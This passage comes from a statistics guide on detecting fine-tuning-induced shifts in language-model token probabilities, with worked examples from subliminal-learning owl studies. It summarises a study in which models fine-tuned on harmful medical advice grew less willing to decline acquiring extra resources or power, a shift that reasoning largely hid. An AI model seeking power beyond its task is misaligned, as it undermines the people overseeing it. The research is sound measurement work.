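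Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive but detects more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one less than that, and so on. It then raises any result that is lower than an earlier one to match the largest earlier result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It multiplies the $j$-th smallest of $M$ p-values by $M/j$, then lowers any result that exceeds a later one to match the smallest later result.

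The two methods disagree about one of Gisler and colleagues' five animals.

| Animal | Gain (percentage points) | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | < 0.001 | < 0.005 | < 0.005 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | < 0.001 | < 0.005 | < 0.005 |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 |

Holm's method suits a study that will name the animals that transferred, because even one false claim matters. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a survey of many animals that picks candidates for a second experiment. It also lets a rank test use fewer controls when many concepts shift. With 39 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.025, which passes if at least 9 of the 18 animals reach it. Holm's method would still need 359 controls for the first animal to pass.

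The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. The other five all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 1/10,001, the smallest p-value a permutation test with 10,000 random resamples can produce. A study that corrects for many tests needs enough resamples for its smallest possible adjusted p-value to fall below the significance threshold.

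Omitting the correction for multiple tests can change which results are significant. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated published bias tests on several language models, and some of their results differed in significance from those of an earlier study. They attribute the differences to that study's use of the Holm correction, which they had omitted because other studies did not use it.

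### Kaplan's measurement design

Kaplan's October 2026 study combines these precautions. After models are fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, the study measures how often a second model judges their answers safe. One set of questions, which tests whether a model declines opportunities to expand its own resources, has 30 stems with six paraphrases each. The intervals come from resampling the stems 10,000 times. Accounting for the paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three.

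The first element of the design is a null test in which every model answered every question twice. The difference between the two sets of answers should be zero. For the questions about resources, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. With token log-probabilities, measuring the same model twice tests only numerical noise, so a more useful null test compares two sham students trained with different seeds. Their adjusted fold increase should be close to 1.

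The second element is a series of known doses. Kaplan fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 examples and varied the share containing harmful advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of safe answers was 5 percentage points lower than in a model trained only on correct advice when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 points lower when half was, 30 when three quarters was and 43 when all of it was. An owl study could similarly mix numbers from an owl-loving teacher and a sham teacher. A preference that grows with the owl-loving teacher's share is harder to attribute to an accident of one run, and the smallest dose that produces a detectable rise shows how sensitive the measurement is.

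Kaplan also states the minimum detectable drift, 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power in Miller's formula. With 30 stems, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points. For a preference study with a standard error of 0.15 nats, it would be 0.42 nats, a 1.5-fold increase.

When the study finds no significant change, it reports how large a change could remain undetected. This bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice had an interval from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so any change is probably within 3 points. The model trained on 25% harmful advice also showed no significant change with reasoning off, but its interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3 points. That result can't rule out a drop of 9 points and should not count as evidence of no change.

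The same calculation helps interpret Gisler and colleagues' test of whether merely mentioning dolphins matters. They trained a student on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of insults about dolphins. The student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the original model (p = 0.127). Working back from the p-value gives a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.2 to +5.4 points. An effect of 5 points is therefore still possible, though it would be much smaller than the 18-point gain they found when the teacher loved dolphins.

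A bound applies only to the conditions of the test. The 75% model that seemed unchanged with reasoning on was 30 points less safe with reasoning off. Kaplan's evidence about training runs is also limited, because Qwen's 75% model and the 100% version of each of the two models tested had a second seed at only one dose each. Readings from different server instances also differed by up to 3 points, which the bounds do not include.

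### Testing against a minimum fold increase

A statistically significant shift may still be too small to matter. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so almost every token's log-probability changes at least slightly, and with precise enough measurement, nearly all of these changes will be significant. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracking can detect that a model has changed with only the letter "x" as a prompt, but detecting a change isn't enough to support a claim about owls.

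Geneticists face the same problem when they compare the activity of thousands of genes between two groups of samples. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* argues that the usual null hypothesis of exactly zero change is implausible, because the genes in a cell are so interconnected. With enough samples, even tiny changes become significant. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to such analyses, reports one comparison in which more than 5,000 genes differed between pregnant and lactating animals.

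A common shortcut in gene-expression analysis is to test whether each gene's log fold change differs from zero, then discard genes whose estimated change is below a cut-off. *edgeR v4*, which describes a software package for this analysis, warns that the shortcut favours genes with low activity and can lose control of the false discovery rate. The estimates for those genes are noisy, so some exceed the cut-off by chance. A rare token whose log fold varies widely between stems could exceed a cut-off in the same way.

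The better method puts the cut-off into the null hypothesis. *From reads to genes to pathways* tests whether changes are significantly greater than 1.5-fold. *Topconfects* gives the formula for one such test, called TREAT. For an estimated log fold $x$ with standard error $s$ and a minimum log fold $e$, it is

$$p = \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| - e}{s}\right)\right] + \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| + e}{s}\right)\right],$$

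where $F$ is the cumulative t distribution. The first term is the chance of an estimate this large if the true change is exactly the minimum. The second covers a true change of the same size in the other direction and is usually negligible. With $e = 0$, the formula becomes the ordinary two-sided t-test.

In the earlier example, 16 prompts gave a mean shift of 0.69 nats, a twofold increase, with a standard error of 0.15. A test against no change gives $t$ = 4.6 and p < 0.001. A test against a minimum increase of 1.5-fold, or 0.405 nats, gives $t$ = (0.69 − 0.405) / 0.15 = 1.9 and p = 0.038. The largest minimum that would still give p = 0.05 is about 1.53-fold, so the data support "at least 1.5-fold". They don't support "at least twofold", because testing an estimate of 2 against a minimum of 2 gives p = 0.5.

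Language-model research has no agreed minimum size for a shift. One sensible way to set a minimum is to use the null test, since if sham students often differ from each other by a factor of 1.3, the minimum should be higher than that. Another way is to use the size of change that would matter in practice, which depends on the baseline probability. The same minimum can also define "no change". The table assumes a minimum of 1.5 and uses 90% intervals, whose lower end corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%.

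| 90% interval for the adjusted fold increase | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.6 to 2.8 | A rise of more than 1.5-fold |
| 0.9 to 1.3 | Any change is smaller than 1.5-fold in either direction |
| 1.1 to 2.3 | A rise, but perhaps smaller than 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 to 2.1 | Undecided |

### A decision rule fixed in advance

The researcher should write the rule down before training the treated models, or at least before reading their probabilities. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the test, controls or prompts that give the best result. Kaplan's study had a mild version of this problem. Kaplan chose two of the seven types of behaviour in a preliminary run partly because they had shifted most. One of them had dropped by about 18 points in that run, but by only 12 when Kaplan measured it again with new stems. Effects selected for their size tend to shrink when measured again, so it is worth confirming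 any selected animal with new prompts.

A rule for an owl study might read as follows.

| Part of the rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | The training run, with 20 stems of three paraphrases averaged within each run |
| Number of seeds | Five treated and five sham runs, each with newly generated numbers |
| Minimum fold | 1.5 |
| Test | One-sided t-test of treated against sham runs, with the minimum as the null hypothesis |
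| Second test | The same test across the 20 stems, which must also pass |
| Correction | Holm, over all the animals tested |
| "No change" | The 90% intervals across runs and across stems both lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5 |

A researcher who requires both tests to pass doesn't need a further correction, because the requirement makes a false positive less likely. If only the test across stems passes, the claim applies to the students the researcher trained, not to the training method. The same limit applies to a study with a single treated run.

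It helps to calculate beforehand how large an estimated increase must be to pass the rule. If runs of the same kind differ with a standard deviation of 0.25 nats, a comparison of five runs of each kind has a standard error of 0.16 nats. The estimated increase must then be at least 2.0-fold to count as a rise of more than 1.5-fold, before any correction for testing several animals. The minimum is 2.3-fold with three runs of each kind and 1.8-fold with ten.

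## A worked example: one model fine-tuned on an owl-lover's numbers

When Cloud and colleagues announced their work on an online forum in 2025, a commenter replied with a small replication. The commenter had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and compared the fine-tuned copy with the original model on three prompts. For each prompt, they requested one output token and the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, then printed the ten tokens with the highest combined probability in the two models. These results are enough to work through the procedure by hand, but they cover only one pair of models and one wording of each question.

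### The favourite-animal question

The first prompt was "What is your favorite animal? Answer in one lowercase word." The table gives the readings for the five complete animal names that the commenter printed and for three fragments.

| Token | Original model | Fine-tuned copy | Raw fold increase | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "owl" | 65.6% | 92.9% | 1.42 | +0.35 |
| "dog" | 0.237% | 0.024% | 0.10 | −2.28 |
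| "wolf" | 0.729% | 0.035% | 0.05 | −3.03 |
| "fox" | 0.127% | 0.626% | 4.94 | +1.60 |
| "lion" | 0.112% | 0.158% | 1.42 | +0.35 |
| "d" | 27.4% | 1.7% | 0.06 | −2.78 |
| "e" | 2.5% | 0.024% | 0.01 | −4.65 |
| "ow" | 0.30% | 3.60% | 11.9 | +2.47 |

The raw fold increase for "owl" is 0.929 / 0.656 = 1.42, close to the largest possible value of 1 / 0.656 = 1.52. The maximum is this low because the original model already answered "owl" about two times in three. The odds of "owl" rose from 0.656 / 0.344 = 1.91 to 0.929 / 0.071 = 13.2, an odds ratio of about 6.9.

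"Ow" may be the first of two tokens that spell "owl". Adding its probability to the target's gives 65.9% before fine-tuning and 96.5% after. This barely changes the raw fold increase (1.46) but doubles the odds ratio to 14.4. The token "d" is probably the start of "dolphin", since Gisler and colleagues found that the original GPT-4.1 nano named dolphins about a third of the time. If so, most of the probability that "owl" gained came from "dolphin".

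The tokens in the table hold 97% of the probability in the original model and 99% in the copy. If the fragments do begin animal names, both models were answering the question, and comparing animals makes sense.

### How the choice of control decides the result

The four controls are "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "lion". Their average change is (−2.28 − 3.03 + 1.60 + 0.35) / 4 = −0.84 nats. Subtracting this from the change for "owl" gives 0.35 + 0.84 = 1.19 nats, an adjusted fold increase of 3.3. The next table repeats the calculation with each control on its own.

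| Control | Change for "owl" minus change for the control | Adjusted fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| "fox" | −1.25 | 0.29 |
| "lion" | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| "dog" | +2.63 | 13.8 |
| "wolf" | +3.38 | 29 |
| All four | +1.19 | 3.3 |

A researcher would report a 29-fold increase using "wolf" but no change using "lion". With "fox", the copy appears to have moved away from owls. The average of all four is the most defensible figure, but it combines values that show effects in different directions.

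The rank test shows no significant effect. "Fox" rose more than "owl" and "lion" rose equally, so the p-value is (1 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Even if "owl" had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.2, the lowest possible with four controls. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain the problem with leaving out the added 1s and reporting only the share of comparisons that beat the observed result. With four controls, that share is zero whenever the target ranks first, which happens by chance one time in five, so treating a zero as significant would give a false-positive rate of 20%.

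The Crawford–Howell t-test uses the sizes of the changes as well as their order. It compares a single case with a small group of controls, and allows for the uncertainty in the group's mean:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar c}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

Here $x$ is the target's change, and $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ controls' changes. The standard deviation is 2.18 nats, so $t$ = 1.19 / (2.18 × 1.118) = 0.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, and the one-sided p-value is 0.33. The 95% interval for the adjusted fold increase runs from about 1/700 to 7,500.

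More controls would help a lot. Rezwan, Docherty and colleagues used this test in *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* (2015) to find abnormal chemical marks on the DNA of individual patients. In patients with one rare disorder, the test found none of the sites that define it when run with five controls. With ten it found many of the affected regions, and with 20 it found all the known ones. Going up to 50 added little.

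The exact tie between "owl" and "lion" probably comes from rounding. In all the commenter's readings, the log-probabilities of any two tokens from the same model and prompt differ by a multiple of 0.125 nats, which is the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. "Lion" was 6.375 nats below "owl" in both models. If the software rounded only the final logits, each could be off by up to 0.0625 nats, and the change in the gap by up to 0.25. The true adjusted fold increase against "lion" could then be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.28. Rounding in earlier layers would widen that range but can't explain the 29-fold figure for "wolf".

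### The least favourite animal

The commenter also asked "What is your least favorite animal?", again requesting one lowercase word. The probability of "owl" rose from below 0.0005%, by the commenter's estimate, to 1.05%, at least a 2,100-fold increase. If fine-tuning had simply made the copy prefer owls, "owl" should have become a less likely answer than other animals.

The printed readings give a weaker bound. The original model's top 20 tokens included "h", at 0.0017%, but not "owl", so "owl" had a probability of at most 0.0017%. That probability therefore rose at least 620-fold, which is still far more than was possible with the favourite-animal question.

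Much of this rise comes from a change in how the copy begins its answers. The original model assigned 98.9% of the probability to "I", "i" and "as", which probably begin disclaimers such as "as an AI". The copy assigned them 41.5%. The probability left for all other answers therefore grew 54-fold, from 1.1% to 58.5%. Dividing the commenter's 2,100 by 54 shows that "owl" rose at least 39-fold as a share of those other answers.

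Other animals probably became more likely too. The token "h", which could begin "hyena" or "hippopotamus", rose from 0.0017% to 34.9%, a 20,600-fold increase. "Peng", presumably the start of "penguin", reached 1.35% in the copy and doesn't appear in the original model's readings. The readings give only a lower limit on the rise of "owl", so they can't show whether it rose more than comparable animals.

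### A three-letter word

The last prompt, "Choose a 3 letter word. Answer in lowercase.", mentions neither animals nor preferences. "Owl" was outside the original model's top 20 but had a probability of 1.5% in the fine-tuned model. The least likely word the commenter printed from the original model's top 20 was "joy", at 0.051%, so fine-tuning made "owl" at least about 29 times as likely.

| Word | Original model | Fine-tuned copy | Raw fold increase |
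|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 81.6% | 39.4% | 0.48 |
| "ant" | 0.084% | 1.96% | 23 |
| "fox" | 0.29% | 1.73% | 5.9 |
| "bat" | 0.33% | 1.19% | 3.6 |
| "joy" | 0.051% | 21.1% | 413 |
| "owl" | at most 0.051% | 1.53% | at least 30 |

The geometric mean of the raw fold increases for the four other animals is 3.9, so the adjusted fold increase for "owl" is at least 30 / 3.9 = 7.6. That is higher than the 3.3 on the favourite-animal question, although the two figures use different controls.

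However, the copy's distribution was flatter on this prompt, which makes rare words more probable. The gap between "cat" and "owl" shrank from at least 7.4 nats to 3.25, a change of at least 4.15. The gap between "cat" and "ant" shrank by almost as much, from 6.9 nats to 3.0, although "ant" had no connection with the teacher's preference. The rise of "joy" shows that training on the numbers also changed the probabilities of words unrelated to animals.

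### Preferring owls or saying "owl" more often

After posting these results, the commenter asked how to tell whether the training had given the model a preference for owls or had just made it more likely to output the token "owl". The second explanation predicts the rises on the other two prompts. These rises don't rule out a preference, because a model that prefers owls may also be more likely to name them when asked for any animal or any short word.

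Reversed questions can separate the two. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used them in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study why language models often decline to act. Their questions describe a situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool would be wise. Most models answered "Yes" less often than the facts warranted, which could mean that they were cautious or that they favoured the word "No". They therefore also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting. If both versions are scored by how strongly the answers favour acting, caution lowers both scores, while a preference for "No" lowers the first and raises the second. In four of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for "No", while the other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

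The same idea works for owls. Let $F$ be the adjusted log fold increase on questions about favourites and $L$ the one on matching questions about least favourites. A preference $p$ should raise $F$ and lower $L$, while a general tendency $w$ to write "owl" should raise both:

$$F = w + p, \qquad L = w - p$$

Therefore, $p = (F - L)/2$ and $w = (F + L)/2$. If $F$ is 1.6 nats and $L$ is 1.2, then $p$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 1.4, so the main effect is that the model outputs "owl" more often. If $L$ is −1.2 instead, $p$ is 1.4 and $w$ is 0.2.

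The calculation needs adjusted figures. The commenter's raw changes are 0.35 nats for favourites and at least 7.65 nats for least favourites, which would put $p$ at −3.65 or lower and suggest that the copy had come to dislike owls. That value results from the ceiling on one prompt and the missing disclaimers on the other. The adjusted $F$ is 1.19, but $L$ is unknown, so the commenter's question remains unanswered. The method also assumes that $w$ is the same for both kinds of question. A researcher can check this by measuring $w$ on questions that don't mention liking or disliking.

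### What the readings lack

The most important omission is a sham baseline, meaning a model fine-tuned the same way on numbers from a source with no preference for owls. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers could cause the drop in disclaimers, the flatter distribution, the rise in "joy" and some of the rise in "owl".

The commenter also trained only one copy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they were trying to explain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar problem with a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

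Seeds don't always matter this much. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to strengthen a grammatical preference. The shift averaged 0.73 over five seeds (standard deviation 0.07), compared with 0.03 in the control condition. With only one copy of the owl model, we can't tell how much its result depends on the seed.

Each question had only one wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire in Spanish and English. On economic questions, only one of five models showed a robust shift in a particular direction with the official wording, but four did when the questionnaire was paraphrased.

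Each prompt also had only one reading. A probability of 66% is in the range where Fu and colleagues found the largest fluctuations between runs. Repeating the readings would show how large the fluctuations are here, though ten readings would estimate their standard deviation only to within about 24%, and 50 readings to within about 10%. An unannounced update to the original model is a smaller concern, since Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored.

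Nobody chose the controls in advance. They are the complete animal names among the ten most likely tokens, and that list depends partly on the copy's own probabilities. In the original model, they were also 90 to 590 times less likely than "owl", so they are badly matched to it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A researcher can't fill these gaps with the same models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. The experiment therefore needs an open-weight model, which also gives the full distribution, so no word is missing because it fell outside the top 20.

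| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Students | 20 from owl-loving teachers and 20 shams, each with its own seed and newly generated numbers |
| Reference students | 3 trained on statements of love for owls, 3 on neutral text about owls |
| Prompts | 20 stems about favourite animals, the same 20 about least favourites and 20 about animals with no mention of preference, with three paraphrases of each |
| Controls | 20 animals matched to "owl" in length and probability, using only the original model's readings |
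| Precision | FP32, with one reading per prompt |
| Main result | The difference in $p$ between owl students and sham students |

The reference students test the method. Those trained on statements of love should have a high $p$, and those trained on neutral text should have a high $w$ and a $p$ near zero. If the two groups have similar values of $p$ and $w$, the reversed questions don't separate preference from word frequency in this model, and the main result will be hard to interpret.

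The number of students follows from a formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos give for a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

$n$ is the number of runs in each group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.4 nats, the true preference is threefold, and the researcher wants to show that it exceeds 1.5-fold. The difference to detect is log 3 − log 1.5 = 0.69 nats. Detecting it takes about seven students in each group, or eight to allow for the small sample.

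Showing that there is no preference takes more students. With eight in each group, the 90% interval for $p$ extends about 0.35 nats either side of the estimate. Even if the true value is zero, the whole interval will fall within a factor of 1.5 in either direction (±0.41 nats) only about one time in five. With 20 in each group, it will do so almost nine times in ten. If a pilot with a few sham students gives a larger $\sigma$ than assumed here, the researcher needs more students rather than more prompts.

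Asking the model about its favourite animal in French provides a further check. If training only made the token "owl" more likely, the probabilities of the French words for owl, "hibou" and "chouette", should not rise. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives some reason to expect a real preference to carry over between languages. It reports that copying the output of certain parts of a model from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept the model named but not the language it answered in.

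*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) measures a concept's probability in a language by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words for it. That could mislead here because "chouette" may share its first token with "chat" (cat) and "chien" (dog), so it is safer to score complete words. If the owl's probability rises in both languages and $p$ is high, that would be good evidence that the students prefer owls. A rise only in English would count against this, but less strongly, because a preference learned from an English-speaking teacher might not transfer fully to French.

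## Checking the shift against what the model writes

For a given prompt, the probability of a first token predicts how often replies will begin with it. If "owl" has a probability of 4% and the software samples at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, then 4% of replies will begin with "owl" in the long run. Doubling the probability doubles that share. If the change in answers doesn't match the shift in probability, the cause may be that the first word of the reply isn't its answer, that the software alters the distribution before sampling, or that the behaviour of interest follows a different prompt.

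### When the first token is not the answer

Chat models often begin with a set phrase. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first tokens of solutions to grade-school maths problems. The chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth about 0.00003%. When the researchers forced it to start with one of the less likely tokens, it still solved almost as many problems, so its first token contained little information about the answer that followed.

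In multiple-choice tests, software often takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, but researchers noticed that the model may choose a different option in its written reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six chat models, using 414 survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained when refusals were excluded.

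The prompt could also move the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt included "C" as a sample answer, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more stable than first tokens when the questions changed in form. The two were similarly stable only in a Mistral model, where they usually matched.

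Later work has largely solved the formatting problem by writing the start of the model's reply, as the section on prompts recommends. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) used the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most likely token was a valid option letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. The same opening raised the share to only 41.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4, so researchers have to check each model separately.

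Even a valid first token can be misleading. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts with "A" and continues "possible answer could be C". Similarly, a reply that starts with "Owls" could end by naming foxes.

Adding an answer opening also leaves the reading sensitive to wording. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models predict how people with given backgrounds would answer political surveys, and compared eight ways of extracting the answers. They reversed the options or replaced them with letters, and measured whether the predictions stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the largest models scored 0.27 with plain first-token probabilities, 0.32 with an answer opening and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. Reading whole animal names avoids bias towards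 particular letters, but the researcher still needs paraphrases.

### Large folds, unchanged answers

Suppose the baseline model gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "owl" 0.1%, so "dog" leads by 6.4 nats. If "owl" becomes ten times as probable relative to "dog", the lead shrinks by 2.3 nats, but "dog" is still 60 times as probable and greedy decoding still outputs it. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their teacher model, which had a preference for bears. Words related to bears reached the ten most likely tokens far more often than before, but the tokens for "bear" itself were still not among the 20 that appeared there most often.

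Temperature changes the size of the effect in the sampled answers. Since a temperature of $T$ divides every logit by $T$, the ratio of "owl" to "lion" in the samples is $e^{(z_{\text{owl}} - z_{\text{lion}})/T}$. An adjusted fold increase of $A$ in the probabilities therefore becomes

$$A_{\text{sampled}} = A^{1/T}.$$

A threefold increase becomes ninefold at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.7-fold at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the output depends only on which word is most probable. If "owl" rises from 48% to 50% while "dog" falls from 50% to 48%, greedy decoding switches from always producing "dog" to always producing "owl", although the probability of "owl" rose only 1.04-fold.

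Many services also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%, and discards the rest. If more likely tokens already add up to 90%, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01% to 1% will still never appear.

A shift in log-probabilities is especially likely to leave a chat model's written answer unchanged, because one answer is often far more probable than the rest. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

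The error is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for description. None of seven attempts to improve the sampling by changing the prompt brought the error below 0.43.

The reason is that the logit gap between the two most likely answers was large, ranging from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. When the gap is 14 nats, the probability of the second answer relative to the first would have to rise by a factor of 1.2 million for the two to be equally likely. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because a 70/30 split at that gap would need a temperature near 17 and the API allows at most 2.

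The problem was smaller in models without chat training. The average distance was 0.20 for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the chat version. In OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, the average distance grew from 0.24 to 0.44 over three stages of post-training. A moderate shift towards "owl" is therefore more likely to appear in the answers of a pretrained model than in those of its chat version.

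In this study, the token probabilities matched the sampled answers, since both were concentrated on one option, but the model's description of its behaviour did not match what it did. Asking a model how often it would name an owl is therefore a poor way to check a probability reading.

In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) used a task where the answers did vary. They had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale, five times each, and read the probabilities of the alternative scores at the point in each reply where the score appeared, rather than at the first token. These probabilities matched the spread of scores in the model's other replies fairly well. Asking the model for percentages again worked less well. Averages based on the stated percentages had a lower correlation with the articles' estimated quality,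 while averages based on token probabilities had a slightly higher one.

### Shifts that answer counts miss

Probabilities can also show a real change before the sampled answers do. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured a particular animal. Their measures of the students' preference included the share of sampled answers that named the animal, using 20 answers to each of 50 questions about favourite animals, and the probability of the animal's name after eight answer openings, such as "My favorite animal is the". The probability rose before the sampled share did, and it could rise even in students whose answers didn't name the animal.

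When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name. The same students mentioned their teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story", so counting one-word answers would have missed most of the effect. "Qwen" is a much less natural reply when the opening of the answer ends in "the", which may be one reason the probabilities are more sensitive than one-word answers.

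*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether probabilities can recover a preference of known size. The researchers trained an open model to show a set level of risk aversion when choosing between financial options, and did this for two levels. They then estimated its risk aversion from the logits of the option labels, using choices that were not in the training data, and recovered both levels precisely. However, the models they studied also responded to economically irrelevant features of the choices.

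### The same trait in another format

A shift that is highly reproducible in one format can be much weaker in another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used steering vectors to change seven behaviours in four chat models, and scored each behaviour by the matching answer's share of the total probability of two options. Effects on the questions used to choose the steering strength had a rank correlation of 0.945 with effects on new questions of the same kind. But the effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely in tests of flattery, refusal and made-up facts.

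*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compares two measures of the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The first takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, sums the log-probabilities of the words the two sentences share, and counts how often the total is higher for the stereotyped group. The second is an entailment test, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. For example, "They are overly sensitive" doesn't follow from "They are transgender". The test counts how often the model rates such a conclusion as more likely for the stereotyped group than for the comparison group. On both measures, 50% means no bias.

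The researchers tested nine models, each in its original form and in two versions with further training meant to reduce bias. For six of the models, they computed correlations between the two measures, using eight ways of scoring the entailment test. The highest $R^2$ was 0.328, so one measure explained less than a third of the variation in the other.

In their published results, the further training lowered the token-probability score in all 18 comparisons with the original models, but the entailment score rose in eight of them. In RoBERTa Base, for example, training on Twitter posts lowered the token-probability score from 69% to 54%, while the entailment score rose from 73% to 78%. A researcher who looked only at the probabilities would have concluded that the training had removed most of the bias.

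This doesn't mean the entailment scores were right. Only five of the 28 pairs of entailment scoring methods had an $R^2$ above 0.5, so these methods often disagreed with each other too. The researchers also had to fine-tune every model for the entailment test, which could have changed the models' biases. They recommend combining both measures with tests of the model's actual use. All nine models date from 2018 or 2019 and have at most 1.6 billion parameters, so the exact correlation may not apply to current chat models.

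### Models that reason before answering

Some reasoning models let the user switch reasoning off. The first token is then part of the answer instead of a chain of thought, but the answer may change.

Kaplan measured this change in the medical-advice study described in the section on significance. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B's results with reasoning on and off. Each figure is the percentage-point change, relative to a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice, in how often the model declined to seek more resources or power than its task required.

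| Harmful share of the advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning off, the shift grew steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose, but with reasoning on, it was undetectable until that share reached 90%. The models' answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern. The model trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers to 42% of these questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

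A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run with the 75% model, the drop was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after up to 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, but that result could be due to chance.

Kaplan suggests that training on examples without reasoning may have mainly changed the model's direct answers. Another possibility is that reasoning restores the effects of the developer's original safety training. A ceiling also explains part of the effect, because reasoning brought even the copy trained on correct advice close to 100%.

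It is unclear whether reasoning would hide a preference for owls in the same way. The first explanation could apply, since number sequences contain no reasoning either. The second is less likely to apply, because developers have little reason to train models not to like owls. Kaplan tested only one reasoning model, so larger ones may also behave differently.

A first-token reading with reasoning off therefore measures how the intervention changed the model's direct answers. It doesn't predict what the model will write after reasoning. That probability is an average over all the chains of thought $r$ that the model might write after the prompt $x$:

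$$P(\text{owl} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{owl} \mid x, r)$$

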